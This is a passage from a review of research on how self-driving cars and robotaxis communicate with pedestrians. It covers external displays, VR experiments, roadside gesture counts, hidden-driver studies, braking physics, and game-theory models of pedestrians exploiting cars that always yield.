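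By 2025, Waymo had gone furthest of the big robotaxi companies in communicating with people outside the vehicle. In 2020 it put a dome of LEDs on the roof to help riders find their car. By 2023 the dome could also show symbols warning that people were crossing or getting in or out, and a message alerting cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo added speakers to communicate with emergency crews and a melody to guide riders with low vision. In 2025 it added the legally required reversing beeps.

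Zoox relied on coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented display in wide use for Baidu's Apollo or Pony.ai, though they read only English-language research and warn that Chinese practice is poorly documented.

Much of this equipment serves passengers. The descriptions do not mention "Stopping", the message that reviewers favour. However, Waymo's warning that someone is crossing may be more useful than it looks. In the earlier example, a driver in the far lane who could read it would know about the pedestrian they cannot see.

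Displays may be scarce partly because the law restricts them, so their scarcity doesn't prove that companies found them useless. Lighting rules in the United States and Canada restrict the colour, position and flashing of exterior lamps, and a UN regulation allows only white symbols in projections onto the road. A company that wanted to put a coloured "stopping" light on its cars might need the law to be changed first.

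### One light for three kinds of road user

Colley and colleagues tested whether a single design could serve people on foot, on bicycles and in cars. Forty people aged 21 to 30, most of them students, took all three roles in virtual reality. As pedestrians, they walked across a two-lane road. As drivers, they used a steering wheel and pedals to turn left at a deadlocked crossroads like the one described above. As cyclists, they pedalled a fixed bicycle, with a fan for wind, and rode straight on while automated cars turned right across their path.

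The interface was a band of cyan light around the car that pulsed when the car was giving way. Participants did each task with and without it, under three conditions: no distraction, bystanders at the roadside, and another road user crossing their path. This made 18 trials of 20 to 30 seconds each.

| Measure | Without light | With light | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.47 |
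| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.51 |
| Understandability (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s | 0.17 |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s | 0.11 |

The ratings improved a great deal, and by similar amounts for drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Behaviour changed much less. Drivers entered the junction about a second sooner, pedestrians showed no significant change, and cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer. The cyclists may have waited for the light before riding on, although they already had priority. The simulator may also have contributed to the delay, since participants found the bicycle's brakes too slow.

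Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can work for everyone. The ratings support this, but the experiment had two limitations. Colley and colleagues describe it as a test of whether people would understand the signal without explanation, yet the introductory text told participants that the strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". The automated car also gave way in every encounter, so the light was never wrong. People evidently like a light that they understand and that is always right, but the experiment does not show how they would respond to one that they don't understand or that is sometimes wrong.

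Some participants complained that the light came too late to help. Colley and colleagues recommend starting the signal when the car is three to five seconds away.

### A message only when there is a conflict

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* that signalling earlier is not always better. They built a display that stays dark until the software infers that the car and the pedestrian are both about to go, or both about to wait.

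The software starts with the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian to the point where the two paths cross at the same moment as the car:

*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*)/*T*²

Here *d* is the pedestrian's distance from that point, *v* is their walking speed, and *T* is the time the car needs to get there. For a pedestrian who is 2 m away and walking at 1.4 m/s when the car is 3 seconds away, the result is about −0.5 m/s². The pedestrian would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the car, so they will probably cross first. The software does the same calculation for the car, using the pedestrian's arrival time.

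Sun and colleagues trained a classifier for each side on 275 encounters that drones had filmed at German junctions, and report accuracies of 95% and 96%. The software turns the results into a value between 0 and 1 for the vehicle, *s*ᵥ, and another for the pedestrian, *s*ₚ, and combines them:

score = *s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

The score is high when the two sides agree on who goes first, and the display shows a message when the score is below 0.9. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 give a score of 0.905, so the display stays dark. If both values are 0.9, the score is 0.18 and a message appears. The message is "WALK" or "DON'T WALK", which is the kind of instruction that reviewers advise against.

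In the experiment, 32 people each made six virtual crossings and were asked to cross as quickly as they could without a collision. An automated car approached at 7 m/s (25 km/h) and either stopped or drove on, while a human-driven car came the other way. The automated car had no display, a message that appeared at a fixed distance of 25 m, or the adaptive message.

| Average result | No display | Message at 25 m | Adaptive message |
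|---|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | | | |
| First look at the car to start of crossing | 6.90 s | 5.44 s | 4.79 s |
| Hesitation | 5.62 s | 4.23 s | 3.45 s |
| Perceived safety (0 to 10) | 6.44 | 7.47 | 7.66 |
| Attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.31 | 6.25 | 7.00 |
| **Car drives on** | | | |
| First look at the car to stopping for it | 3.04 s | 2.96 s | 2.17 s |
| Perceived safety (0 to 10) | 5.75 | 6.84 | 7.33 |
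| Attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.11 | 5.97 | 7.17 |

Sun and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough calculation. When the car stopped, people started crossing 0.6 standard deviations sooner with the fixed message than with none, and 1.0 sooner with the adaptive one. They started only about 0.3 sooner with the adaptive message than with the fixed one, so most of the gain came from having any message.

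In trials where the car stopped, the adaptive message always appeared, so its advantage there came from timing. The fixed message lit up at 25 m, but the car did not brake until 15 m. For about 1.4 seconds, people saw "WALK" on a car that was still coming at full speed, which may be why some hesitated. At 7 m/s, the car was 3.6 seconds away when the message lit up, within the window that Colley and colleagues recommend. An early message may not help much if the car's movement seems to contradict it.

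Sun and colleagues claim that the display maintains safety, but their experiment leaves this claim untested in the most important case. "WALK" appeared while a human-driven car was approaching in the other lane, when the instruction could be wrong. Yet they report how narrowly participants and the human-driven car missed each other only for the trials in which the automated car drove on.

### Over-reliance

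People may stop checking a display that is nearly always right. If each message is right 999 times in 1,000, someone who meets ten cars with such displays a day will see a false message about once every 100 days, and by then they will have little reason to doubt it.

The experiments show signs of this. In Sun and colleagues' study, the fixed message lowered participants' attention to their surroundings by about a point. In Ye and colleagues' study, people who trusted displays more had more serious conflicts in the near lane.

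Defenders can answer that people who understood displays better had fewer such conflicts, so teaching should help, and that the adaptive message restored most of the lost attention. Engineers could also link the word "stopping" to the brakes so that it lights only when the car is slowing. This works well for messages about intention, though it makes the display little more than a brake light on the front of the car. It doesn't help with "walk", because a robotaxi can't control the brakes of the car in the next lane.

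### Several people and several cars

Everyone near a car can see its display, and they may not all need the same message. If a robotaxi shows "walk" to a woman on the left kerb, a boy on the right may think the message is meant for him.

Stating the vehicle's intention avoids much of this, because "stopping" is equally true for the woman, the boy and the driver behind. A pedestrian can still mistake it for an invitation to cross when a robotaxi is only letting a passenger out, and may then be in front of the vehicle when it is ready to leave. The ADS must then detect the pedestrian and wait, as it would have to without a display.

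A display on one car can save time, but that saving could disappear once most cars have one. Ye and colleagues' participants waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds when cars in both lanes had displays, compared with 11.7 seconds when none did. Showing messages only in a conflict might preserve the saving, but Sun and colleagues tested their software on only one automated car at a time.

### People who cannot see or read the message

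Blind pedestrians can't see a light, and the written word "stopping" doesn't help a child who can't read or a visitor who doesn't know the language. Sounds are hard to hear in traffic, and would add to the noise if every car played them. Vibration requires a device that most people don't carry. Tran and colleagues found only 11 studies that focused on people with different physical, sensory or cognitive abilities.

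Blind people can lose a means of communication when a visual display replaces a human driver. A driver's nod never helped them, but a driver could also wind down the window and call out.

The better reply is to signal through more than one sense, as some pedestrian crossings do with sounds and vibration. Tran and colleagues recall that these signals were once controversial, and that major organisations of blind people in the United States took opposite sides. The debate later shifted from whether to have the signals to which crossings needed them. Such signals suit cars less well than crossings, though, because a crossing is fixed and a blind pedestrian can learn where it is. Waymo's melody helps a customer find the right car, which is much easier than telling a stranger that it is safe to cross.

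### From virtual reality to the street

Tran and colleagues cite a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, which found that tests of displays tend to produce clear, positive results in virtual reality but more mixed ones with physical prototypes and cars with hidden drivers. The three experiments above all used virtual reality, mainly with people in their twenties. In two of them, the cars moved at 14 and 25 km/h.

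Participants also knew they were there to look at automated cars, and had instructions or practice runs to introduce the displays. People on an ordinary street don't have that knowledge or preparation. In the 2020 outdoor test described in the previous section, few people found the signals noticeable and nobody understood them.

Researchers can defend virtual reality as the only place where they can safely show someone a false "walk" with a car coming. The artificial setting affects both messages, so the comparison between "walk" and "braking" is more likely to hold on a real street than the number of seconds saved. People who cannot be hurt may step out more readily than they would in front of a real car, so the 53% who were misled could be an overestimate. But even a small fraction of that rate would be too high for a message on every robotaxi in a city.

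## The case that movement and ordinary signals are enough

The alternative to a display is to rely on how the vehicle drives. On this view, people at the kerb already decide whether to cross mainly from a vehicle's speed, its distance and whether it is slowing down. A robotaxi that slows early and clearly for them therefore needs no new kind of signal, and its indicators, brake lights, hazard lights and horn can convey most of what else they need to know.

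Researchers use "implicit communication" for what people learn from a vehicle's movement, and "explicit communication" for gestures, headlamp flashes and the horn. Supporters of displays want them to replace the missing driver's signals. Critics reply that drivers hardly ever signal to pedestrians, so there is little to replace, as de Winter and Dodou (2022) report in *External human–machine interfaces*.

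### Counting gestures at the roadside

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed pedestrians and drivers at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017. None of the places had traffic lights, and the speed limit was generally 50 km/h. Two observers picked a pedestrian who was about to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. One watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver, from when the pedestrian was a few metres from the kerb until they reached the far side. The observers took turns calling out what they saw into a voice recorder, choosing from 99 types of event, such as "waved hand", which the researchers later merged into 20. Of 989 observations, the researchers kept the 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same space at about the same time.

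| Site | Interactions | Drivers who gestured | Pedestrians who gestured | Drivers who slowed for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 200 | 3 of 138 | 8 of 199 | 59 of 200 |
| Athens junction | 211 | 5 of 168 | 9 of 211 | 36 of 211 |
| Munich junction | 107 | 5 of 50 | 4 of 107 | 23 of 107 |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 3 of 53 | 9 of 87 | 10 of 87 |
| Munich jaywalking spot | 25 | No data | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
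| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 3 of 66 | 8 of 71 | 52 of 71 |

Altogether, drivers gestured in 19 of 475 cases (4%) and pedestrians in 38 of 700 (5%). Two drivers flashed their headlamps and none sounded the horn. Drivers slowed down much more often, especially at the zebra crossing, the only site where pedestrians had priority.

The counts do not include eye contact. The observers dropped it from their list after a pilot because they could not tell with certainty when it happened. Lee and colleagues instead questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed at the three junctions. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, but 27% of the whole group reported that the driver had returned their eye contact. If these reports were accurate, returned eye contact was not rare.

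In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) coded video of busy traffic where pedestrians had to negotiate their way across. They found explicit communication "rare to non-existent" and concluded that eye contact does not play a major role.

A third study, *Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017), found somewhat more gesturing. It used 346 short clips from about 240 hours of dashcam video, most of them from the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk. More than 90% of pedestrians looked towards the traffic before crossing. Of the 162 responses to drivers' actions that the researchers coded, 71 were stops and 24 (15%) were nods or hand gestures. Where there was no traffic light or stop sign, most people crossed once the driver slowed or stopped. The few who walked out in front of a car that kept going did so when it was far away (25.7 seconds away on average) or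 stuck in a traffic jam.

Both sides can cite the 90% of pedestrians who looked as evidence, because a dashcam cannot show whether they were looking at the driver or at the car.

Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe an American study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters. These cues included movement and gaze as well as waving, so the result is compatible with very few gestures, even though it seems to suggest otherwise.

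Gestures are rare, at least on European roads of this kind, but they may still matter. At the 4% rate, a robotaxi that encounters 200 pedestrians a day would have eight encounters in which a human driver would have gestured. Those eight could be the important ones, because people may gesture precisely when movement has failed to settle who goes first. De Winter and Dodou make a related point in favor of displays, which is that unclear movement causes a large share of today's crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. But this supports clearer braking at least as well as it supports a display.

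### Eye contact through a windscreen

People who say they make eye contact with drivers may be mistaken. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) photographed a car from a pedestrian's viewpoint in nine kinds of light, at distances from 5 to 30 m. The driver looked ahead, looked at the camera, or was absent. They showed the photographs online to two groups of about 180 people. One group was asked whether there was a driver, and the other where the driver was looking.

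Beforehand, 66% of participants said they try to make eye contact when they cross, and 79% believed pedestrians can do so through a windscreen. At 15 m, participants said they couldn't tell where the driver was looking in 91% of their answers. Across all distances, when they did give an answer about the driver's gaze, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the end, only 53% still believed that eye contact through a windscreen was possible.

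A car at 25 mph (40 km/h) covers 15 m in 1.3 seconds. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that at this speed more than 99% of pedestrians would have started crossing before they could see the driver's eyes. That conclusion applies to a car that keeps its speed. Someone who waits until the car has almost stopped has time to look, and in about 40% of answers at 5 m, participants reported that the driver's gaze was visible. The experiment also used photographs on a screen, which may show less than a person would see in the street. It therefore rules out eye contact as the way people deal with fast traffic, but not with cars moving at walking pace.

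Eye contact also has some effect when people can see it. In an online experiment reported in *From sight to insight*, a Delft doctoral thesis (Onkhar, 2025), the car's movement had the dominant effect, but a driver's eye contact also made pedestrians feel safer and more likely to cross. Onkhar calls eye contact a "should-have" and thinks some kinds of display would help preserve the comfort people have now. This is a modest claim about comfort, since a pedestrian can cross safely in front of a robotaxi and still miss having eye contact with a driver.

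### Cars with a hidden driver

If drivers' signals mattered a great deal, people should struggle when they can't see a driver. Researchers can test this by hiding the driver so that the car looks empty.

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat, using a wire frame under a normal seat cover with see-through fabric at the head. The driver steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". It drove up to a crosswalk and round a traffic circle on the Stanford campus, while cameras recorded 67 people who encountered it.

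Interviewers spoke to 30 of the 67 people who encountered the car. Twenty-four had noticed there was no driver, and 26 believed the car was driving itself. Yet people mostly walked in front of it as they would in front of any car, and only two of the 67 clearly avoided it by walking around it.

Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly moved forward again just as someone was about to cross. People then slowed down, hesitated and looked for a driver inside the car. This is the study's most useful result for both sides, because nobody needed a driver's signal while the car behaved as expected, but people looked for the driver when it didn't.

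The setting was favourable because pedestrians had priority at the crosswalk, it was daylight, and students in Silicon Valley may be unusually relaxed about automation. But later studies found much the same on public roads. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore and colleagues drove a car with a hidden driver and no display through everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it. A companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), reports that they crossed with little hesitation, although the car gave no signal except stopping.

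People do look at the car for longer. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li and colleagues (2020) repeated the method in the Netherlands with 130 people and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour around the car. Groups looked at it for longer than people on their own did, whereas groups looked at a normal car for less time than people on their own. Curiosity could explain this as easily as confusion, since people in a group can point the car out to each other.

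Lee and Domeyer describe two more recent studies. In Germany, Harkin and colleagues sent an apparently driverless car round a corner at traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists started to cross sooner than with an ordinary car and turned their heads towards it more often, but did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7% correctly identified it as automated. Most of the cyclists in the Dutch study mentioned earlier wanted to be able to recognise automated vehicles, but only 30% noticed that there was no driver before the experimenters asked. The figure rose to 98% when they were asked.

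People who haven't noticed that the driver is missing can't be waiting for a nod. Lee and Domeyer also pass on the observation that studies tended to find a change in behaviour when they told participants about automated vehicles beforehand, and often found none when they did not. This helps explain why survey answers differ from behaviour on the street.

There is some evidence against this. Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* reports that in a Swiss trial of a driverless vehicle by the research institute Empa, many people looked for eye contact with someone in control. Older pedestrians in particular did this, and they were also more afraid of the technology. A study of students on a campus would not have revealed this difference. Researchers have since used the method with larger samples, including 520 pedestrians in *I, AV*, a test of human-like displays by Large,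 Hallewell and colleagues.

All the hidden-driver studies are limited because a person was driving. They show that people manage without a visible driver when a car moves as a human would move it, but they don't show whether an ADS moves that way.

### How a car shows that it is giving way

A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* at a rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way is *v*/2, so its stopping distance is

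*d* = *v*²/2*a*

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 32 m and 4.6 seconds to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². Halving the braking rate to 1.5 m/s² doubles both, to about 64 m and 9.3 seconds.

Suppose two cars have to stop at the same point in front of a pedestrian, one braking firmly and the other gently. The car that brakes gently has to start braking 64 m before that point. The other can continue for another 2.3 seconds without slowing down. The times in the table are measured from when each car is 64 m from the stopping point.

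| | Firm braking (3 m/s²) | Gentle braking (1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to brake | 2.3 s | 0 s |
| Has lost a quarter of its speed | 3.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Has lost half its speed | 4.6 s | 4.6 s |
| Stands still | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |

With the car that brakes gently, a pedestrian who crosses once it has lost a quarter of its speed can start 1.2 seconds sooner, but one who waits for it to stop waits more than two seconds longer. Early braking therefore saves time only if pedestrians trust the car's slowing enough to cross before it stops. Lee and colleagues found that drivers slowed for pedestrians more often than they stopped, and suggest that automated vehicles need not stop completely either. The earlier studies they cite disagree on whether pedestrians wait for a full stop.

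Gentle braking is also harder to see. The brake lights are at the back, so someone in front has to judge the car's speed mainly from how fast its image grows. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, the image widens at a rate of roughly *wv*/*d*². The next table gives this rate for a car 1.8 m wide, one second after each kind of braking starts, and for a car that passed the same starting point at the same moment and kept its speed.

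| | Image of the braking car widens by | Image of a car that has not braked widens by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking, from 64 m | 0.49° per second | 0.56° per second | 0.08° per second |
| Firm braking, from 32 m | 2.9° per second | 4.3° per second | 1.4° per second |

The visible difference is nearly twenty times larger for the firm car, mostly because it is closer. The gentle car's image is growing faster than it was before the driver braked (0.35° per second), because the car is now nearer. To a pedestrian, a car that is already braking to yield can therefore look like one that is not slowing down.

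An obvious remedy is to brake firmly for a moment at 64 m and then ease off. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² for one second slows to 39 km/h and then needs only about 1.1 m/s² to stop in the remaining distance. This nearly doubles the visible difference after the first second, but the difference is still small at that range, and the car takes over 10 seconds to stop. Lee and Domeyer report that Mohammad and colleagues tried something similar in a driving simulator, where an automated car braked in brief "nudges" in an overtaking scenario. The nudges did not affect which gaps drivers accepted or how quickly they responded, perhaps because the drivers could not perceive them.

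Even people who notice that a car is slowing may not know why. At the Leeds junction, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic and 30% for the pedestrian under observation, so a pedestrian who assumed that every slowing car was letting them cross would often have been wrong.

A vehicle's position in the road can help pedestrians tell whether it will yield. Lee and Domeyer report a study by Yang and colleagues that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. Drivers who were going to yield moved sideways towards the pedestrian, while drivers who weren't going to yield moved away, presumably to leave room as they passed. An ADS could do the same, although a car moving towards them might alarm pedestrians who didn't know the pattern.

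Where a vehicle stops also seems to matter. The Chemnitz and Berlin researchers whose shuttle study found no effect of who was driving ran another study, on braking, in the same two months of 2026. They varied the shuttle's stopping distance and how its braking changed as it slowed. Both substantially influenced how pedestrians perceived the encounter, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. These results are preliminary and concern people's impressions rather than when they stepped out, but they fit the movement view well.

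### Low-speed standoffs

Road users can't communicate through speed and braking when everyone is stopped. *Designing a new language for cars*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a self-driving car that wants to turn left into a narrow road. Another car is blocking the entrance and waiting because the self-driving car has priority, so neither moves if both follow the rules.

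A well-designed ADS could avoid this by stopping far enough before the turning that the other driver sees a space to pull out into. If it stops too close, it would have to reverse or flash its headlamps, and a flash can mean either "go ahead" or "watch out".

Lee and colleagues warn that explicit communication may be more common in deadlocks, at close range and on slower roads than those they observed. These are also the places where a person has the best chance of seeing a driver's face. The roadside counts therefore give little support to the view that movement is enough in these situations, and the case for a display is strongest there. The gain may still be small, since the light that Colley and colleagues tested at a deadlocked crossroads saved drivers about a second.

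### Vehicles that stop for no visible reason

A stopped robotaxi looks the same whether it is giving way, waiting for remote assistance or unable to continue. The Stanford car caused the most confusion when it stopped and then moved again.

Ordinary signals can separate some of these cases. Hazard lights can show that a vehicle is not about to continue, and an indicator can show that it is about to pull out from the kerb. For the rest, the ADS can make its departure easy to see by pulling away slowly. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² travels 1 m in the first second and 4 m in the first two. At 0.5 m/s² it travels 25 cm in the first second and 1 m in the first two, which gives a person in front of it time to step back. The ADS should not move towards anyone it has detected, so a slow start mainly protects people it has missed.

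Other road users cannot tell from a car's movement how long it will stay stopped. A pedestrian can walk round it, but a bus driver stuck behind a robotaxi mainly needs to know how long the wait will be. A display might show this if the ADS had the information, but often the ADS would not have it yet.

### Blind pedestrians

The argument assumes that people can see the vehicle. Blind pedestrians rely on hearing, and the braking that gives sighted people the earliest cue is probably the hardest to hear, because a car that slows gently over 64 m changes its sound very gradually. An electric car that has stopped may be silent, leaving a blind person at the kerb unable to tell whether a robotaxi is waiting for them or the road is empty.

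Electric cars in Europe and the United States must make an artificial sound at low speeds. People can use the sound to hear a car coming, but not to know that it is giving way. Where a crossing has no audible signal, those who argue that movement is enough cannot explain well how pedestrians who can't see the car would know this.

### Countries where gestures matter more

Lee and colleagues found few gestures in all three cities, which is reassuring for a company that wants to use the same software across Europe. But pedestrians in Athens were more likely than those in Leeds or Munich to say they used eye contact to show they wanted to cross. In Munich, 70% said they stepped forward, although only 14 people answered there. An ADS that looks only for a step towards the road could miss some pedestrians in Athens who signal with eye contact.

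Nods and hand gestures are more common in the dashcam clips from Ukraine and Canada than in the roadside counts, but the figures are hard to compare because Rasouli and colleagues' 15% is a share of pedestrians' coded responses, while Lee and colleagues' 5% is a share of all interactions. Counts from three European cities are also weak evidence about places where drivers seldom give way and pedestrians cross by negotiating with each driver in turn. If people there rely mainly on gestures, a robotaxi that signals only by braking clearly will be harder to deal with than a human driver. A company planning to enter such a city could cheaply check how much people rely on gestures by sending two observers with a voice recorder before it sends any cars.

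## Whether people take advantage of vehicles that always yield

If robotaxis brake early and clearly for everyone who steps into the road, people will come to expect it and may stop waiting for robotaxis to pass before crossing. Millard-Ball (2018) predicted this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

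Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued to planners in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that people could take advantage of self-driving cars. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. A self-driving car removes that doubt, so people can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and cars would get through busy city centres more slowly. Planners could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or by giving the streets over to pedestrians.

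### When stepping out pays

A simple version of the argument needs three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the approaching vehicle fails to yield, *T* the value of the time saved by not waiting, and *C* the cost of being hit. A pedestrian who waits gains nothing and loses nothing. One who steps out gains *T* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *C* with probability *p*, so stepping out pays when

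(1 − *p*)*T* − *pC* > 0, or *p* < *T*/(*T* + *C*)

With *T* = 1 and *C* = 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,001.

| Chance that the vehicle fails to yield | Expected gain from stepping out |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −99.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9.0 |
| 1 in 10,001 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +0.9 |
| 0 | +1 |

As *p* falls towards zero, so does the expected harm from a collision, however severe the collision would be. A pedestrian who is certain that the car will stop has no selfish reason to wait.

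But a *C* of 10,000 is low. If the wait is ten seconds, it makes a collision equivalent to waiting 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose as much time in a fatal collision as in about 126 million ten-second waits. Crossing would then make sense only if a robotaxi failed less than once in 126 million times, which nobody could learn from their own crossings. People don't do this sum at the kerb, though, and many already cross in front of human drivers who are much less reliable. The prediction is most plausible for people who have crossed safely so often that they no longer think about being hit.

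To take advantage of self-driving cars, pedestrians also have to know which cars drive themselves, a condition that The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* takes from Millard-Ball's paper. If human drivers fail to yield 1 time in 1,000, self-driving cars always yield, and the two look alike, the average risk falls below the threshold only when more than nine cars in ten drive themselves. This is why carmakers worry that a lamp identifying self-driving cars would invite bullying, but people can already recognise most robotaxis.

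### A car that never makes anyone wait

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models both sides of the encounter. Its model, Sequential Chicken, is named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

1. A pedestrian and a car approach the point where their paths cross, each a number of squares away.
2. On every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two.
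3. If they are level and only one slows down, the other goes first.
4. If they reach the crossing point together, they collide, and both lose an amount measured in seconds of delay.

The best strategy can be found by working backwards from the crossing point. If the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*, the value *v*(*y*, *x*) of their position is the value of a small game with four possible results: *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1), *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2), *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) and *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2). When both are equally far from the crossing point, each does best to decide at random whether to slow, with a chance of slowing that rises towards one half as they get closer. If that chance were one half on every turn, they would have a one-half chance of staying level each turn, and would still be level after ten turns in about one game in 1,000.

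So the best strategy for both sides includes a small chance of a collision. A car that always slowed down would remove that chance, but every pedestrian could then go first. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) discusses this as the "freezing robot problem".

A car that always yields would wait longer where more pedestrians cross. If pedestrians arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second and the car needs a gap of *g* seconds, its average wait in seconds is (e^(*qg*) − 1)/*q* − *g*. The table uses a gap of 6 seconds.

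| Pedestrians arrive on average every | Average wait for the car |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.6 minutes |

A car that always gives way would hardly be delayed on most streets, but it would barely move outside a station at rush hour. The same would be true of a human driver who always gave way.

Cars could discourage people from stepping out by occasionally refusing to yield, but they would then hit some people the threat cannot deter, including small children and people who have not seen the car. By the inequality above, a refusal rate just over 1 in 10,001 would make waiting the better choice. At that rate, if 1,000 people who cannot be deterred stepped out in front of a fleet each day, it would hit one about every ten days.

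Camara and Fox reject this as unethical, and note that the law might treat such a death as premeditated. They look instead at milder penalties a car could impose more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or coming uncomfortably close. Coming close might deter even people who know the car will stop, because it is still unpleasant.

The model also leaves out a real car's ability to stop completely. A robotaxi could approach as if it were going to go first, then brake at the last safe moment. Fox would answer that people learn to recognise a bluff, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

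### Twenty crossings in front of a real vehicle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried the model on a small self-driving vehicle carrying one passenger. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly a third of their normal pace. The passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

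Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. This is poor evidence that they took advantage of the vehicle, because the experimenter started it closer after a pedestrian had gone first and further away after the vehicle had. That procedure pushes the result towards an even split.

The model fitted best when a collision was counted as equal to only 3 seconds of delay. People presumably didn't fear a vehicle moving at that speed with someone ready to stop it. In earlier virtual-reality experiments that Camara and Fox describe, participants behaved as if a collision were almost infinitely worse than a delay.

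The passenger had to make an emergency stop in only 3 of 540 crossings. The participants responsible all said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. This is close to Millard-Ball's prediction, since they pushed in because they believed something would stop the vehicle.

### Should a car edge forward?

Human drivers often get through a crowd by creeping forward. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked whether an automated vehicle should ever do the same if it might injure a pedestrian who did not move. The Scottish commission counted 125 replies, with about 60 strongly against and about 30 in favour, mostly with conditions.

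Fox supported edging through, arguing that a vehicle that posed no credible threat would make no progress. Wayve, a British self-driving company, thought it would probably be necessary in most city centres. Deafblind UK would accept it only if the vehicle was certain to stop before touching anyone, because some people cannot see or hear a vehicle coming or get out of its way.

Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact. This is the right place to draw the line. A car that creeps forward and then stops can still get through a crowd of people who are walking, because most of them would rather step aside than have a car so close. But it should not creep towards a group standing around someone injured on the road, and the law commissions doubted that a system would always recognise such a group.

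### Reasons people may still wait

The first limit is physical, because a car cannot yield to someone who steps out within its stopping distance, however it is programmed. *p* therefore depends on when the pedestrian steps out. Camara and Fox divide the space in front of a car into three zones. In the crash zone, nearest the car, nobody can prevent a collision. In the trust zone, beyond it, only the car can prevent one. In the escape zone, furthest away, the pedestrian can get clear without help. Someone who takes advantage of a robotaxi has to step into the trust zone on purpose, and a misjudgement of a few metres could put them in the crash zone.

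Most people also follow norms that aren't in the inequality. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a review of studies of robots in public places, finds that bystanders repeatedly make room for robots and adapt to their movement. People gain nothing by stepping aside for a delivery robot, so they aren't acting only to save time.

Passengers and cameras may also deter some people, since anyone who holds up a robotaxi delays whoever is inside, and the car records it. The law firm Kennedys told the law commissions that automated vehicles were well placed to film people who obstruct them, and suggested criminal penalties. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any new law restricting where people can cross. Without such a law, a recording of someone crossing a British street in front of a robotaxi is unlikely to have consequences for that person.

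Finally, human drivers also yield to pedestrians. Most drivers in the roadside counts described earlier slowed for them at the zebra crossing, and few drivers will keep going when they see someone already in the road. A robotaxi therefore gives pedestrians less of a new opportunity to take advantage than the model suggests, especially when the next lane is full of human drivers.

### Impatience, obstruction and vandalism

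Millard-Ball's model assumes that people step out in front of a robotaxi to save time, as a commuter might to catch a bus. It does not explain why someone would take the time to stand in front of one for five minutes, or spray paint over its sensors, just to cause trouble. A more assertive car would do little to prevent this behaviour and might even make a better target.

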